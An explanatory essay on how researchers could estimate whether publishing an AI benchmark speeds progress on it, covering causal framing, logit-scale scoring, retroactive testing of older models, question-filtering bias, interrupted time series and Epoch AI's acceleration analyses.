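# Study designs for estimating whether releasing an AI benchmark speeds progress on it

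## What would it mean for a benchmark's release to speed progress?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. MMLU, one of the best known, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Researchers have used benchmarks since the late 1950s. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes how they split the data into a training set and a test set, let model builders use the training set however they like, and rank the models on the test set. According to the essay, competition on such rankings is the main way machine learning has advanced.

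Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the leading models from 2024 on all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, so close together that the differences could be noise. Researchers call this saturation. In early 2025, MMLU's lead author helped write a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. The best model at its release, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 13.4%. About a year later, Google's Gemini 3.1 scored 44.7%.

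If scores on a benchmark rise after its release, the release may have sped progress by giving developers a target, or models may have been improving anyway and the benchmark only recorded it. Several study designs can help distinguish these possibilities, though no published study seems to have estimated the effect of a release directly.

### Why people disagree about it

The question comes mostly from people who worry about the risks of advanced AI and would therefore like it to arrive later. The forum post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that, for anyone who sees more than a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, speeding up public progress is "obviously bad". Yet people with these same worries build some of the most prominent benchmarks.

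Guthmann (2026), in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* ("EV" is expected value), asked whether benchmarking does more good than harm, and listed faster AI development first among the costs. Michael Dickens replied that this was by far the biggest cost. He said benchmarks speed development by making the growth of AI capabilities more visible, which attracts investment, and by helping companies learn how to build stronger systems. In another reply, Nick Laing added that benchmarks also create competition for first place in a table with clear targets.

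The most concrete evidence for the investment route concerns the best-known graph from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The graph plots how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time it takes a human. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by a contributor to METR's set of tasks, notes that the venture capital firm Sequoia cited the graph in January 2026 as grounds for betting on AI agents. The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, which Gordon Moore came to describe as a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. But Sequoia's citation shows only that investors read the graph, since they might have spent just as much without it.

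*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a related conjecture that AI systems may still be poor at learning continually over long periods partly because nobody has a strong benchmark for it.

People who build these tests, however, think the tests are needed for decisions about safety. In the AXRP podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein explained that METR mainly fears a sudden acceleration once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, and wants to know how close that is. Paul Christiano, who helped to incubate the team that became METR, made the fullest case for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He granted that better evaluations could inspire more effective research and attract money. But he thought that recent progress had come mainly from scale and efficiency, and that the people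 pushing hardest already knew their models' weaknesses better than any outsider. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times the harm from acceleration. Others add that developers have plenty of internal tests to use as targets.

Dickens doubts the benefits because he thinks people with power tend to ignore alarming results. That dispute is separate from the one over harms, which depends mainly on how much releasing a benchmark speeds progress, something both sides have had to guess.

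### The release effect

Imagine two worlds that are identical until the day of release. In one, the writers publish their benchmark. In the other they lock it in a drawer, but quietly run every new model on it, so that scores exist in both worlds. Let Y(published) be the best score at some later date in the world with publication, and Y(not published) the best score on the same date in the world without it. Then:

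release effect = Y(published) − Y(not published)

Statisticians call these two quantities potential outcomes. We can observe only one of them for any given benchmark. For a published benchmark, the one we can't observe is Y(not published), the counterfactual, and every design for estimating the release effect is a way of guessing it.

The rise that everybody can see is a different quantity:

observed rise = (Y(not published) − score at release) + release effect

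Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 31.3 percentage points in about a year. The release could have contributed nothing to that rise, and the graph would look exactly the same. There are good reasons to expect a large rise even if releasing a benchmark has no effect. Developers have been putting more money and computing power into training every year, and Rein conceded on AXRP that this might simply be the cause of METR's trend. Benchmark designers also usually choose questions that current models fail, so scores start near the floor and have little room to fall.

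The "not published" case also has to specify which other benchmarks are available. If ten similar tests of olympiad mathematics already exist, withholding an eleventh changes very little, because developers will aim at the other ten. Withholding the first public test of a neglected skill could matter much more. The claim that developers do not lack targets therefore means that Y(not published) would be almost as high as Y(published). This is compatible with targets mattering a great deal in general.

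The effect also depends on when it is measured. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through work on language-model agents would slow later progress by about half a day, because early investment uses up the easy improvements. He considered any slowdown from zero to nine-tenths of a day plausible. If a benchmark's release works like that, an estimate made six months afterwards will overstate the speedup that remains after three years.

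### Three kinds of gain

Suppose a group publishes 400 mathematical proofs, each with one planted mistake, and asks models to identify the line that contains it. The best model finds 80 of the mistakes, or 20%. A year later, the best score is 35%. Any of three different histories would produce this increase.

In one, copies of the answers spread across the web and into the next model's training data. The model memorises 60 answers that it would otherwise have got wrong, which brings it to 140 out of 400. On newly written proofs of the same sort it still scores 20%. This is an item-specific gain, confined to the published questions. (A developer can also produce one without any memorising, by training many versions of a model and keeping whichever happens to do best on these 400 items.)

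Alternatively, a developer reads how the group planted its mistakes and generates 50,000 more proofs in the same style to train on. The model gets used to answering with a line number and learns where such mistakes tend to appear. The result is a task-practice gain, meaning that the model does better on new proofs made the same way but is no better at refereeing a real mathematics paper.

In another possible history, researchers conclude from the low score that their models don't check their own reasoning, and they find a way to train the models to check it. Scores rise on the 400 proofs, on new proofs, and on other tests of careful mathematical reading that look nothing like the benchmark. This is the only history with an ability gain, meaning an improvement in the skill that the group set out to measure.

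The three gains depend on different parts of what the group made public. Memorising requires the items themselves, practice requires a description of them, and the new training method needed little more than news of a bad score. In reality the gains occur together, and the effects of practice are hard to separate from gains in ability. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, noted that METR's published task descriptions show how many of its longer tasks come from cybersecurity contests, so a developer could raise its result by training on such contests. A model trained this way might be better at cybersecurity, but it would not be better at long tasks in general, which is how most readers would interpret the graph.

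Whether a release effect is welcome depends heavily on this division. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) credits benchmarks with having "accelerated iteration and competition", but blames their popularity for overfitting, gaming and selective reporting. Someone who fears faster AI progress should worry most about ability gains. Item-specific gains cause a different problem by making models look more capable than they are. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems compares the effect of practice to an exam in which a worse student has crammed harder. It recommends giving every model the same preparation before the test. This is a way to correct for training on the test task, which means using knowledge of an evaluation task in training without using its items.

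### Faster at one thing, or faster overall

Even a pure ability gain need not mean that AI as a whole is progressing faster. A developer has limited researchers and computing power. If a new mathematics benchmark draws ten people away from work on coding, mathematical ability improves sooner and coding ability later, and total progress may not change. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) treats benchmarks as a possible influence on the direction of machine learning as well as its pace. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites findings that research increasingly concentrates on a small set of datasets, many of them borrowed from other settings.

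Leading developers seem to specialise to some extent. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gave each model a single capability score based on its results on many tests, then looked for tests where that score predicted badly. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. It doesn't show whether benchmarks caused the difference, but it does suggest that developers can shift effort between capabilities.

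The speedup should also be specific to the ability the benchmark measures, not part of a general rise in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analyzed scores across many benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared, and that models' values on this factor tracked their release dates fairly well. Because newer models are better at most things, scores on different benchmarks usually rise together, which makes it hard to isolate improvement in a single ability.

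The investment route makes this worse. If a striking graph brings more money into AI, and that money is spent on computing power that helps with everything, scores rise on all benchmarks together. A researcher who compared the benchmark behind the graph with other benchmarks would find no difference, even though this is the kind of acceleration that critics of benchmarking fear most.

### From percentages to months

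Percentages are a poor unit for comparing rates of progress, because they bunch up at both ends. Going from 50% to 55% is a modest improvement. Going from 94% to 99% means getting rid of five-sixths of the remaining errors. Researchers therefore often convert a score p, written as a fraction, to the logit scale:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The ratio inside the brackets is the odds of a correct answer, and the logarithm is natural. A score of 50% is 0 logits, 10% is about −2.2 and 90% is about +2.2. Adding one logit takes a model from 5% to 12.5%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. If a model family improves steadily in logits, its percentage score will rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If researchers release a benchmark just before the quick rise, the release will appear to have caused it.

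Some empirical support for the scale comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with this equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability, and σ is the S-shaped inverse of the logit. The logit of the score is therefore α × (C − D), which is linear in capability. They estimate that the most capable models gain about 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On a benchmark with an α of 2.7, that is roughly 1.5 logits a year. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose at a similar rate, from 13.4% to 44.7%, or 1.65 logits, in about a year.

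A release effect in logits can be converted into time by dividing it by the rate of progress there would have been without the release. If that rate is 1.5 logits a year, and scores a year after release are 0.3 logits higher than they would otherwise have been, then they reached that level 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2 years, or about 2.4 months, earlier than they would have without the release. This lead stays at 2.4 months if the release caused a one-off jump of 0.3 logits, but grows by another 2.4 months every year if the release permanently raised the rate of progress from 1.5 to 1.8 logits a year.

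An effect of 2.4 months would be easy to miss. It would be about seven percentage points at a score of 50%, and little more than two at 90%. Scores also rise in steps, when developers launch new models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) used records from eight leading developers to calibrate how often they make advances on benchmarks, and most of its median intervals are between 2.6 and 4.75 months. If one launch were delayed by about three months, the delay could hide an effect of this size or be mistaken for one.

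The logit scale also has weaknesses. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25% on average, and errors in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%, so a researcher should rescale scores between the real floor and the real ceiling before taking logits. Ho and colleagues also found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as an S-curve. An apparent release effect therefore deserves little trust if it appears on only one of the two scales, logit or raw percentage.

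### When does a release happen?

Most benchmarks have several dates that could count as the day of release, and developers get something new on each.

| Date | What developers can do from then on |
|---|---|
| Announcement | See that models fail at a skill that people care about |
| Paper | Write practice material to the same recipe |
| Data | Train on the items, or choose between models by their scores on them |
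| Leaderboard | Compare themselves with rivals in public |
| First use by a major developer | Expect customers and journalists to ask for their score |

Such dates can be months apart, as they are for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* dates its introduction to November 2024, and OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model that December. But Ho and colleagues list its release date as 28 February 2025. A researcher who used their date would place o3's record before the release and so treat it as progress that the benchmark could not have influenced.

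OpenAI's own date may be earlier than any of these. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions it would not receive. This access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on any of the material, but OpenAI could start aiming at FrontierMath before its competitors had heard of it. Most of those competitors never got the problems, so the release date of a benchmark like this differs from company to company.

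Release dates can also rule out effects. In a comment responding to *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, the essay about METR's graph, one reader noted that METR published the graph on 19 March 2025, so it cannot have influenced any model released earlier, up to and including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model released a few weeks after a benchmark had already been through most of its training when the benchmark came out, so any ability gain has to come in a later model.

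Setting the date too late puts months in which developers were already responding into the "before" period, which makes the earlier trend look steeper than it was and the release effect look too small. Setting it too early puts months when nobody could have responded into the "after" period, which also makes the effect look too small. The gap between November 2024 and the end of February 2025 is longer than the 2.4-month effect in the example above. A researcher who tries all five dates and reports the one with the sharpest change has had five chances to find a pattern in noise. It is much better to choose the date before looking at the scores, and to choose it for the kind of gain being studied, for example the data date for memorised items or the paper date for practice.

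## What can be learned from scoring older models on a newer benchmark?

A graph of scores on a benchmark usually starts at about its release date, because nobody outside the project could run the test earlier, so it can't show whether progress sped up after release. In the example of the 400 proofs with planted mistakes, the best score rose from 20% at release to 35% a year later, a rise of 0.77 logits. If the best model from a year before release would have scored 8%, the best score was already rising by 1.06 logits a year, and progress slowed after release. If that model would have scored 15%, the earlier rise was only 0.35 logits a year, and the pace more than doubled after release.

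Many older models can still be run, so researchers can score them retroactively on a new benchmark. This gives a record of progress that the benchmark's release can't have influenced. METR did this for its 2025 graph of task lengths, which starts with models from 2019.

### Running the test on old models

The researcher first picks models by release date, for example the strongest one available in each quarter from two years before the benchmark's release to as long as possible after it. It's best to fix the list before scoring anything, because it is tempting to drop a model whose score is inconvenient. One name can cover several models. GPT-4o, for example, has versions released on different days, and Epoch AI treats such versions as separate models when it combines benchmark results.

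Scoring older models also requires access to them. Anyone can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public, but a closed model is available only while its developer keeps serving it. A public model can also perform differently depending on which company hosts it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared hosts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, and one performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because it never received the setting. Hosts also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with established ones such as Qwen3. If a researcher scores old models years after their launch and new ones in launch week, the new ones may look worse than they are.

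Every model should then get the same prompt, tools and token budget, which is a cap on how much text it can process or write. For question-and-answer tests, Epoch AI leaves the randomness of the answers at each model's default, adds no general instructions, and asks for step-by-step reasoning without showing any solved examples. The exact wording of the prompt matters little for recent models on such tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond. The test has so few questions that this spread could be due to chance.

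The scaffold matters much more. This is the software that lets a model act as an agent by giving it tools and passing back the results. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. A difference that large could easily mask the seven-point release effect in the earlier example.

It is less obvious that every model should get the same token budget. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to do GPQA Diamond properly, so a limit that was ample for a model from 2023 would be too low for it. A generous limit makes more sense if the question is what models could do by a given date. Epoch AI instead takes each model's best score across settings. This probably favours newer models a little, because they often have several reasoning-effort settings, which give them more chances at a lucky score.

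The last step is to grade all the answers the same way and plot each score at the model's release date. A model released in 2023 belongs at 2023 on the graph, even if the researcher tested it in 2026.

### Where the older scores go wrong

Companies withdraw closed models, including some that were the strongest of their time. If a researcher replaces one of those with a weaker public model, the earliest scores are too low. The trend before the benchmark's release then looks too steep, and any effect of the release looks smaller than it was. Results on other tests from the time can at least indicate how much weaker the substitute was.

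Older models also had shorter context windows, so they could take in less text at once. A task that includes 20,000 tokens of code won't fit into a window of 8,000, however well the model can program. It is reasonable to record this as a failure when measuring what the model could do in practice. To measure programming skill, the researcher should leave the result blank or use only tasks that fit every model in the series.

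Tools cause a similar problem. A scaffold from 2026 may require models to request tools in a format that older models weren't trained to use, so they fail before they get to the substance of the task. Epoch AI found that scaffolds make the most difference for weaker models, which makes comparisons over time less reliable. One check is to run each old model with both the new scaffold and one from its own period. If the trend before the benchmark's release differs a lot between the two, it partly reflects how compatible the models are with the scaffold.

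Scores near zero can hide years of progress. On a test of 100 questions, two models with true accuracies of 0.01% and 0.5% will both most likely score zero, even though they are 3.9 logits apart, which is more than two and a half years of progress at 1.5 logits a year. A score of zero also has no finite logit, so it is better to treat it as "somewhere below 3%", which is roughly what zero out of 100 establishes, than to plot it as a point.

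*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) warns that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress on its benchmark. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options each, so blind guessing on those could earn up to 4.8% overall. Four of the eight models in the paper's main results scored less than that.

Finally, developers may have had access to the test before the public did. OpenAI, for example, had early access to FrontierMath. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam tried out their questions on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts. This put draft questions on the companies' servers, though it isn't evidence that anyone trained on them. If anyone did, the last few models before the benchmark's release would score too high, and the effect of the release would look too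 small. Tests that sort their questions by the date they were written can help detect this.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions by requiring contributors to try each one on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. About 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers, and the public test now has 2,500.

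Removing questions that existing models can solve makes a benchmark harder, but it distorts comparisons between the models used for filtering and all other models. Suppose two equally able models, A and B, each solve 300 of 1,000 candidate questions, and 180 of these are the same for both. If the designers remove every question A solved, 700 remain. A scores 0% on these, while B solves 120, or about 17%. If B was released after A, this difference would look like progress.

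The filtering can only use models that exist before the benchmark does, so models built later are not subject to it. The false jump therefore appears at the release date, which makes the problem worse because that is when a researcher would look for a release effect.

How far B's score falls depends on how similar the two models are. If A and B had solved questions independently, only about 90 would have been solved by both, and B would have kept its score of 30%. If they had solved exactly the same 300, both would have scored zero. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), which studied earlier language models, warned that filtering can be unfairly hard on a model built from the same pretrained model as the filter. It also found that with strong filters, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on two tests of whether one sentence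 follows from another, which is close enough for a few questions to change the ranking.

Humanity's Last Exam may contain an example of the bias. On questions without images, o1 scored 7.8%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out about six weeks later and was not used in the filtering, scored 13.4%. The gap is 0.6 logits, or around five months of progress at 1.5 logits a year. Some of it could easily come from the filter. But o3-mini's lead was concentrated in mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and physics, while the two models tied in computer science and o1 did better in the humanities. That looks more like a real difference in skill than a general benefit from not being used in the filtering, although a filter also lowers the filtering model's score most in subjects where that model had solved the most questions.

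Nor did every model that escaped do well. Grok 2 was not one of the filters, yet at 3.0% it scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were. (Filtering models can score above zero because their answers vary from one run to the next.)

The simplest remedy is to leave the filtering models, and preferably their close relatives, out of the trend. This helps, but it doesn't restore the original picture. Add an older and weaker model, Z, which solves 150 of the 1,000 candidates, including 110 that A also solves:

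| Model | Release | Score on all 1,000 questions | Score on the remaining 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Well before the benchmark | 15% | 5.7% |
| A (the filter) | Just before the benchmark | 30% | 0% |
| B | After the benchmark | 30% | 17.1% |

Scores seem to collapse and then leap when A is included. Leaving A out makes the graph look sensible, but the filter has still widened B's lead over Z from 0.89 logits to 1.23. Weak models get most of their points from easy questions, and A solved most of those, so the filter removed a larger share of Z's correct answers than of B's.

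Unfiltered questions avoid the problem altogether. On the full 1,000, A and B both score 30%, as they should. Designers could set aside a random sample of candidate questions before any model sees them, have experts check that sample, and use it for the historical comparison. The sample would be easier than the filtered benchmark, so it would saturate sooner. *Humanity's Last Exam* can't easily supply such a sample now, since only questions that had passed the filter went on to human review. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) made a similar recommendation for a different reason: filtering can remove questions that test necessary skills if the filtering model has already mastered them. It suggested running conventional benchmarks regularly, with occasional contests on questions chosen to defeat particular systems.

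### Placing models that never took the same test

If an old model is no longer available, or is certain to score zero, its results on other tests can still show roughly how capable it was. Ho and colleagues use such results in the statistical model described earlier, in which a score depends on an AI model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D and slope α.

Two tests can be linked through a single model that has taken both. Suppose an old model scores 50% on test P and 12% on test Q, and both tests have a slope of 1. Those scores are 0 and about −2 logits, so Q is about two units harder than P. A newer model has never taken P but scores 50% on Q, so it is about two units more capable than the old one, and we would expect it to score about 88% on P.

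Real results contain many such links, which never agree perfectly. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that bring predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. They drop models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because these models have too few links to be placed reliably. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the steady rise in capability that they find isn't built into the method.

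Epoch AI maintains a continuously updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Its scale, described in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, 150. Before fitting, Epoch AI corrects scores for random guessing and for known errors in a test. The correction for errors can be large, since the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers.

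The scale is weakest before 2023. Ho and colleagues leave earlier results out of their main analysis, and Epoch AI excludes earlier models from the index, because there is so little data. The years from 2019 to 2023 contribute only a handful of models and about 100 scores. Recent benchmarks can't distinguish between early models. As Ho and colleagues point out, the original GPT and the much more capable GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath. That leaves old tests such as HellaSwag and LAMBADA, for which the index relies on scores reported by developers, who may have used different setups.

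When Ho and colleagues put the early results back in, their estimate of the pace of progress fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Progress may really have been slower then, but the data are too thin to be confident. They also estimated a bigger jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, contrary to many users' impressions, and suggested unreliable early estimates as one possible reason. This seriously limits studies of MMLU, which dates from 2020, and other benchmarks of that era, because nearly all of the period before their release falls in the least reliable part of the scale.

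### Why an estimated score can't replace a real one

The same statistical model can fill in missing scores. For each benchmark in the index, Epoch AI publishes a curve that gives the expected score at any level of capability, so a researcher who can't run an old model could use the curve to impute its score. This works tolerably well for estimating how a model would have done, but it can't detect a change specific to one benchmark.

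To see why, suppose a release raises the score of every later model by 0.3 logits on the new benchmark and changes nothing else. For those models:

logit(score) = α × (C − D) + 0.3 = α × (C − (D − 0.3/α))

The two expressions are identical, so scores raised by the release effect look the same as scores on a slightly easier benchmark. If all the real scores come from models built after release, the fitted difficulty will be D − 0.3/α, which is too low. Scores imputed for the older models from that difficulty will be 0.3 logits too high. The scores will then show no jump at release, and the researcher will conclude that the release had no effect.

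High correlations between benchmarks don't solve this problem. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* found an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks, and a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the index. The second figure is high partly because the benchmarks are inputs to the index. More importantly, a rank correlation measures only how similarly two benchmarks order the models. Later models already tend to rank higher, so adding 0.3 logits to all of their scores could leave the order unchanged.

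Nothing can replace real scores from models that predate the benchmark. With a handful of these scores, spread over a range of capabilities, a researcher can estimate α and D from the older models alone and then check whether later models score above the fitted curve. The older models' scores need to be clearly above zero, and none should come from a model used to choose the questions.

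## Does the trend in scores bend when the benchmark is released?

Once a researcher has real scores for models from before and after a benchmark's release, the obvious test is to fit a trend to the earlier ones and check whether the later ones depart from it. Statisticians call this an interrupted time series. Researchers in medicine and public policy often use it to estimate what a new law or guideline changed. For a benchmark released on date T, the equation is:

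logit(score) = b0 + b1·t + b2·D + b3·(t − T)·D + error

Each model contributes one score. The date the model came out, in years, is t, and D equals 0 for models released before the benchmark and 1 for later ones. For the earlier models, both terms with D vanish, leaving a straight line with height b0 at t = 0 and a slope of b1 logits a year. At the benchmark's release date, T, b2 shifts the line up or down, and b3 changes its slope from then on. The error is the difference between a model's score and the line, which arises because some models are better or worse than usual for their date.

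Suppose the fit gives b1 = 1.5, b2 = 0.1 and b3 = 0.3. Scores jumped by 0.1 logits at release and then rose by 1.8 logits a year instead of 1.5. A year after release, they are 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 logits above the pre-release trend, which is a lead of 0.4 / 1.5 years, or 3.2 months. After two years, the gap is 0.7 logits and the lead is 5.6 months. The fit doesn't show whether the gain comes from memorised answers or better mathematical reasoning, because both raise scores.

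The gap between the lines, b2 + b3·(t − T), measures the effect of the release only if scores would have continued along the old line without it. Scores from after the release can't test this assumption, but a long, straight run of earlier scores makes it more plausible. Anything else that changed the pace of progress around T will also look like a release effect. For benchmarks from 2024 or 2025, the arrival of reasoning models is an obvious candidate.

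Designers don't choose benchmark release dates at random, which makes this worse. People tend to write a test of a skill when models are just beginning to show it, which may also be when progress on that skill was about to speed up anyway.

### A bend with no change of pace

The equation uses logits because percentages can bend on their own. Take a benchmark on which the best models score 5% at release, and suppose that they improve by exactly 1.5 logits every year, before and after:

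| Date | Logits | Score | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year before release | −4.44 | 1% | |
| Release | −2.94 | 5% | 4 points |
| One year after | −1.44 | 19% | 14 points |
| Two years after | 0.06 | 51% | 32 points |

Anyone who fitted straight lines to the percentages would conclude that the rate of progress more than tripled in the year after release and then doubled again. Progress appears to accelerate only because scores were about to enter the steep part of the S-curve when the benchmark was released. Most new benchmarks are released at roughly this point on the curve, so on a graph of percentages, nearly all of them will appear to have sped up progress.

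### Delay and anticipation

Models take months to build, so even a large release effect won't show up immediately. Suppose a benchmark raises the pace by 0.3 logits a year, but only from nine months after its release. If the researcher sets T to the release date and has two years of evenly spaced models after it, the fit will on average show a slope change of only 0.2 logits a year and a false drop in scores of about 0.09 logits at release.

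One remedy is to leave out the models from the months in between, and another is to move T later by a fixed lag. The right lag depends on the kind of gain. Within weeks, a developer can use benchmark scores to choose between finished versions of a model, whereas a new training method might not reach customers for a year. The researcher should choose the lag before seeing the scores, for the same reason that the release date should be chosen in advance.

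Developers with early access to the benchmark, as OpenAI had to FrontierMath, can also respond before T, which makes b1 too high and b3 too low. The researcher could drop these developers' models from those months, or estimate the effect only for companies that got no early access.

### Which models to include

Many graphs of AI progress show only record-setting models, meaning those that beat every earlier one. This keeps weak and cheap models from dragging down the trend, but it makes the result depend on how many models are tested. For the period before the release, the researcher has to run the older models and might manage one per quarter. After the release, developers test nearly every model they launch. If the scores of five equally able models scatter randomly with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, the best of the five will on average be almost half a logit above the typical score.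 Going from one model per quarter to five could therefore raise the record by about that much at the release date. The researcher has to choose models by the same rule before and after the release, for example by including every numbered flagship from the same three companies.

The scores are also not fully independent. Two models from one company may share most of their training data, so if one does unusually well, the other probably will too. The problem is worst when a researcher turns the record into a daily series by carrying the best score forward until a new model beats it. Two years then give 730 data points, which may come from only eight models. A standard regression would treat all 730 as independent and greatly understate the uncertainty. One solution is to resample whole models, or whole companies, when estimating the uncertainty.

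### How large a bend has to be

Few benchmarks have enough models to reveal anything but a very large change. Imagine ten independent models spread evenly over the two years before release and ten more over the two years after, with a residual spread of 0.4 logits around the trend. The standard error of the slope change is:

standard error of b3 = 0.4 × √(2/S)

S is the sum of the squared distances, in years, between the ten dates on one side and their average. Here it is 4.07, so the standard error is 0.28 logits a year. A real change has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.8 logits a year, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. The release would therefore have to raise the pace from 1.5 to 2.3 logits a year. A one-off jump would have to be about 0.9 logits, or seven months of progress.

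If the release raised the pace from 1.5 logits a year to 1.8, this study would detect the change less than one time in five. Detecting it reliably would take about 80 models on each side of the release. If the ten models on each side were five pairs of nearly identical models, the threshold would rise from 0.8 to about 1 logit a year.

A longer period helps much more than extra models do, because the slope estimate depends mostly on scores from near the start and end of the period. Twenty models over four years on each side of the release would give about as precise an estimate as 80 over two years. But a benchmark rarely gives useful scores for eight years. If models score 5% at release and scores rise by 1.5 logits a year, models from four years earlier would score about 0.01%, and models from four years later would score about 95%.

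So finding no significant bend is weak evidence that release has no effect. In the example, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.55 logits a year in each direction, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with release having sped up progress by a third.

### Placebo dates

A researcher who finds a bend should then refit the equation using several false release dates. If three of twelve false dates produce a slope change as large as the one at the real date, there is little reason to credit the release. This test also helps when progress has been speeding up gradually, because a smooth upward curve will show a bend at the false dates too. The test is rough because neighbouring dates share most of their models, so they aren't independent trials.

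Researchers can also estimate the date of the bend from the data. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI did this for its capabilities index, using the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and found that 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The index rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after.

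The acceleration looks fairly solid. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two trend lines fit better than one about 80% of the time on the stricter of two measures that penalise extra parameters. The date of the acceleration is much less certain. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and SWE-bench and GPQA both came out in those 17 months. So even with a near-doubling of the pace of progress, we can't tell which event came just before it.

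### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The most thorough work of this kind is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It looked at four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time
- an index built from individual questions on several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath
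- a similar index for WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working code for machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of these. The simplest was one straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and for the rest, and a third allowed a single break at whatever date best fit the data. The other five were smooth curves that get steeper over time: a straight line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

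A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted scores they hadn't been fitted to. For METR's time horizons, it fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured the curve's error on later models. It then added the next model and repeated the process until no models were left. Epoch AI calls this expanding-window cross-validation. Its main measure, chosen beforehand, was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off.

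Epoch AI ran every analysis on four versions of the data to check whether the choice of models was driving the result. One used record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two were daily series, one of which joined the records with sloping lines so that more frequent launches wouldn't automatically look like faster progress. Epoch AI also checked whether the ranking of the curves changed when it dropped single models or short stretches of data, but it describes this check as approximate, not a formal test.

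Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line, and this held in all four versions of the data. The pair of lines predicted best across those three measures, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the smooth curves predicted nearly as well, so the study couldn't determine the exact rate of growth. In an update using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models gained 14 index points a year and other models gained 6.

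WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because developers haven't been training models for the test's format, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It notes that the other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where developers have deliberately aimed for improvement and a computer can check the answers. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real bend.

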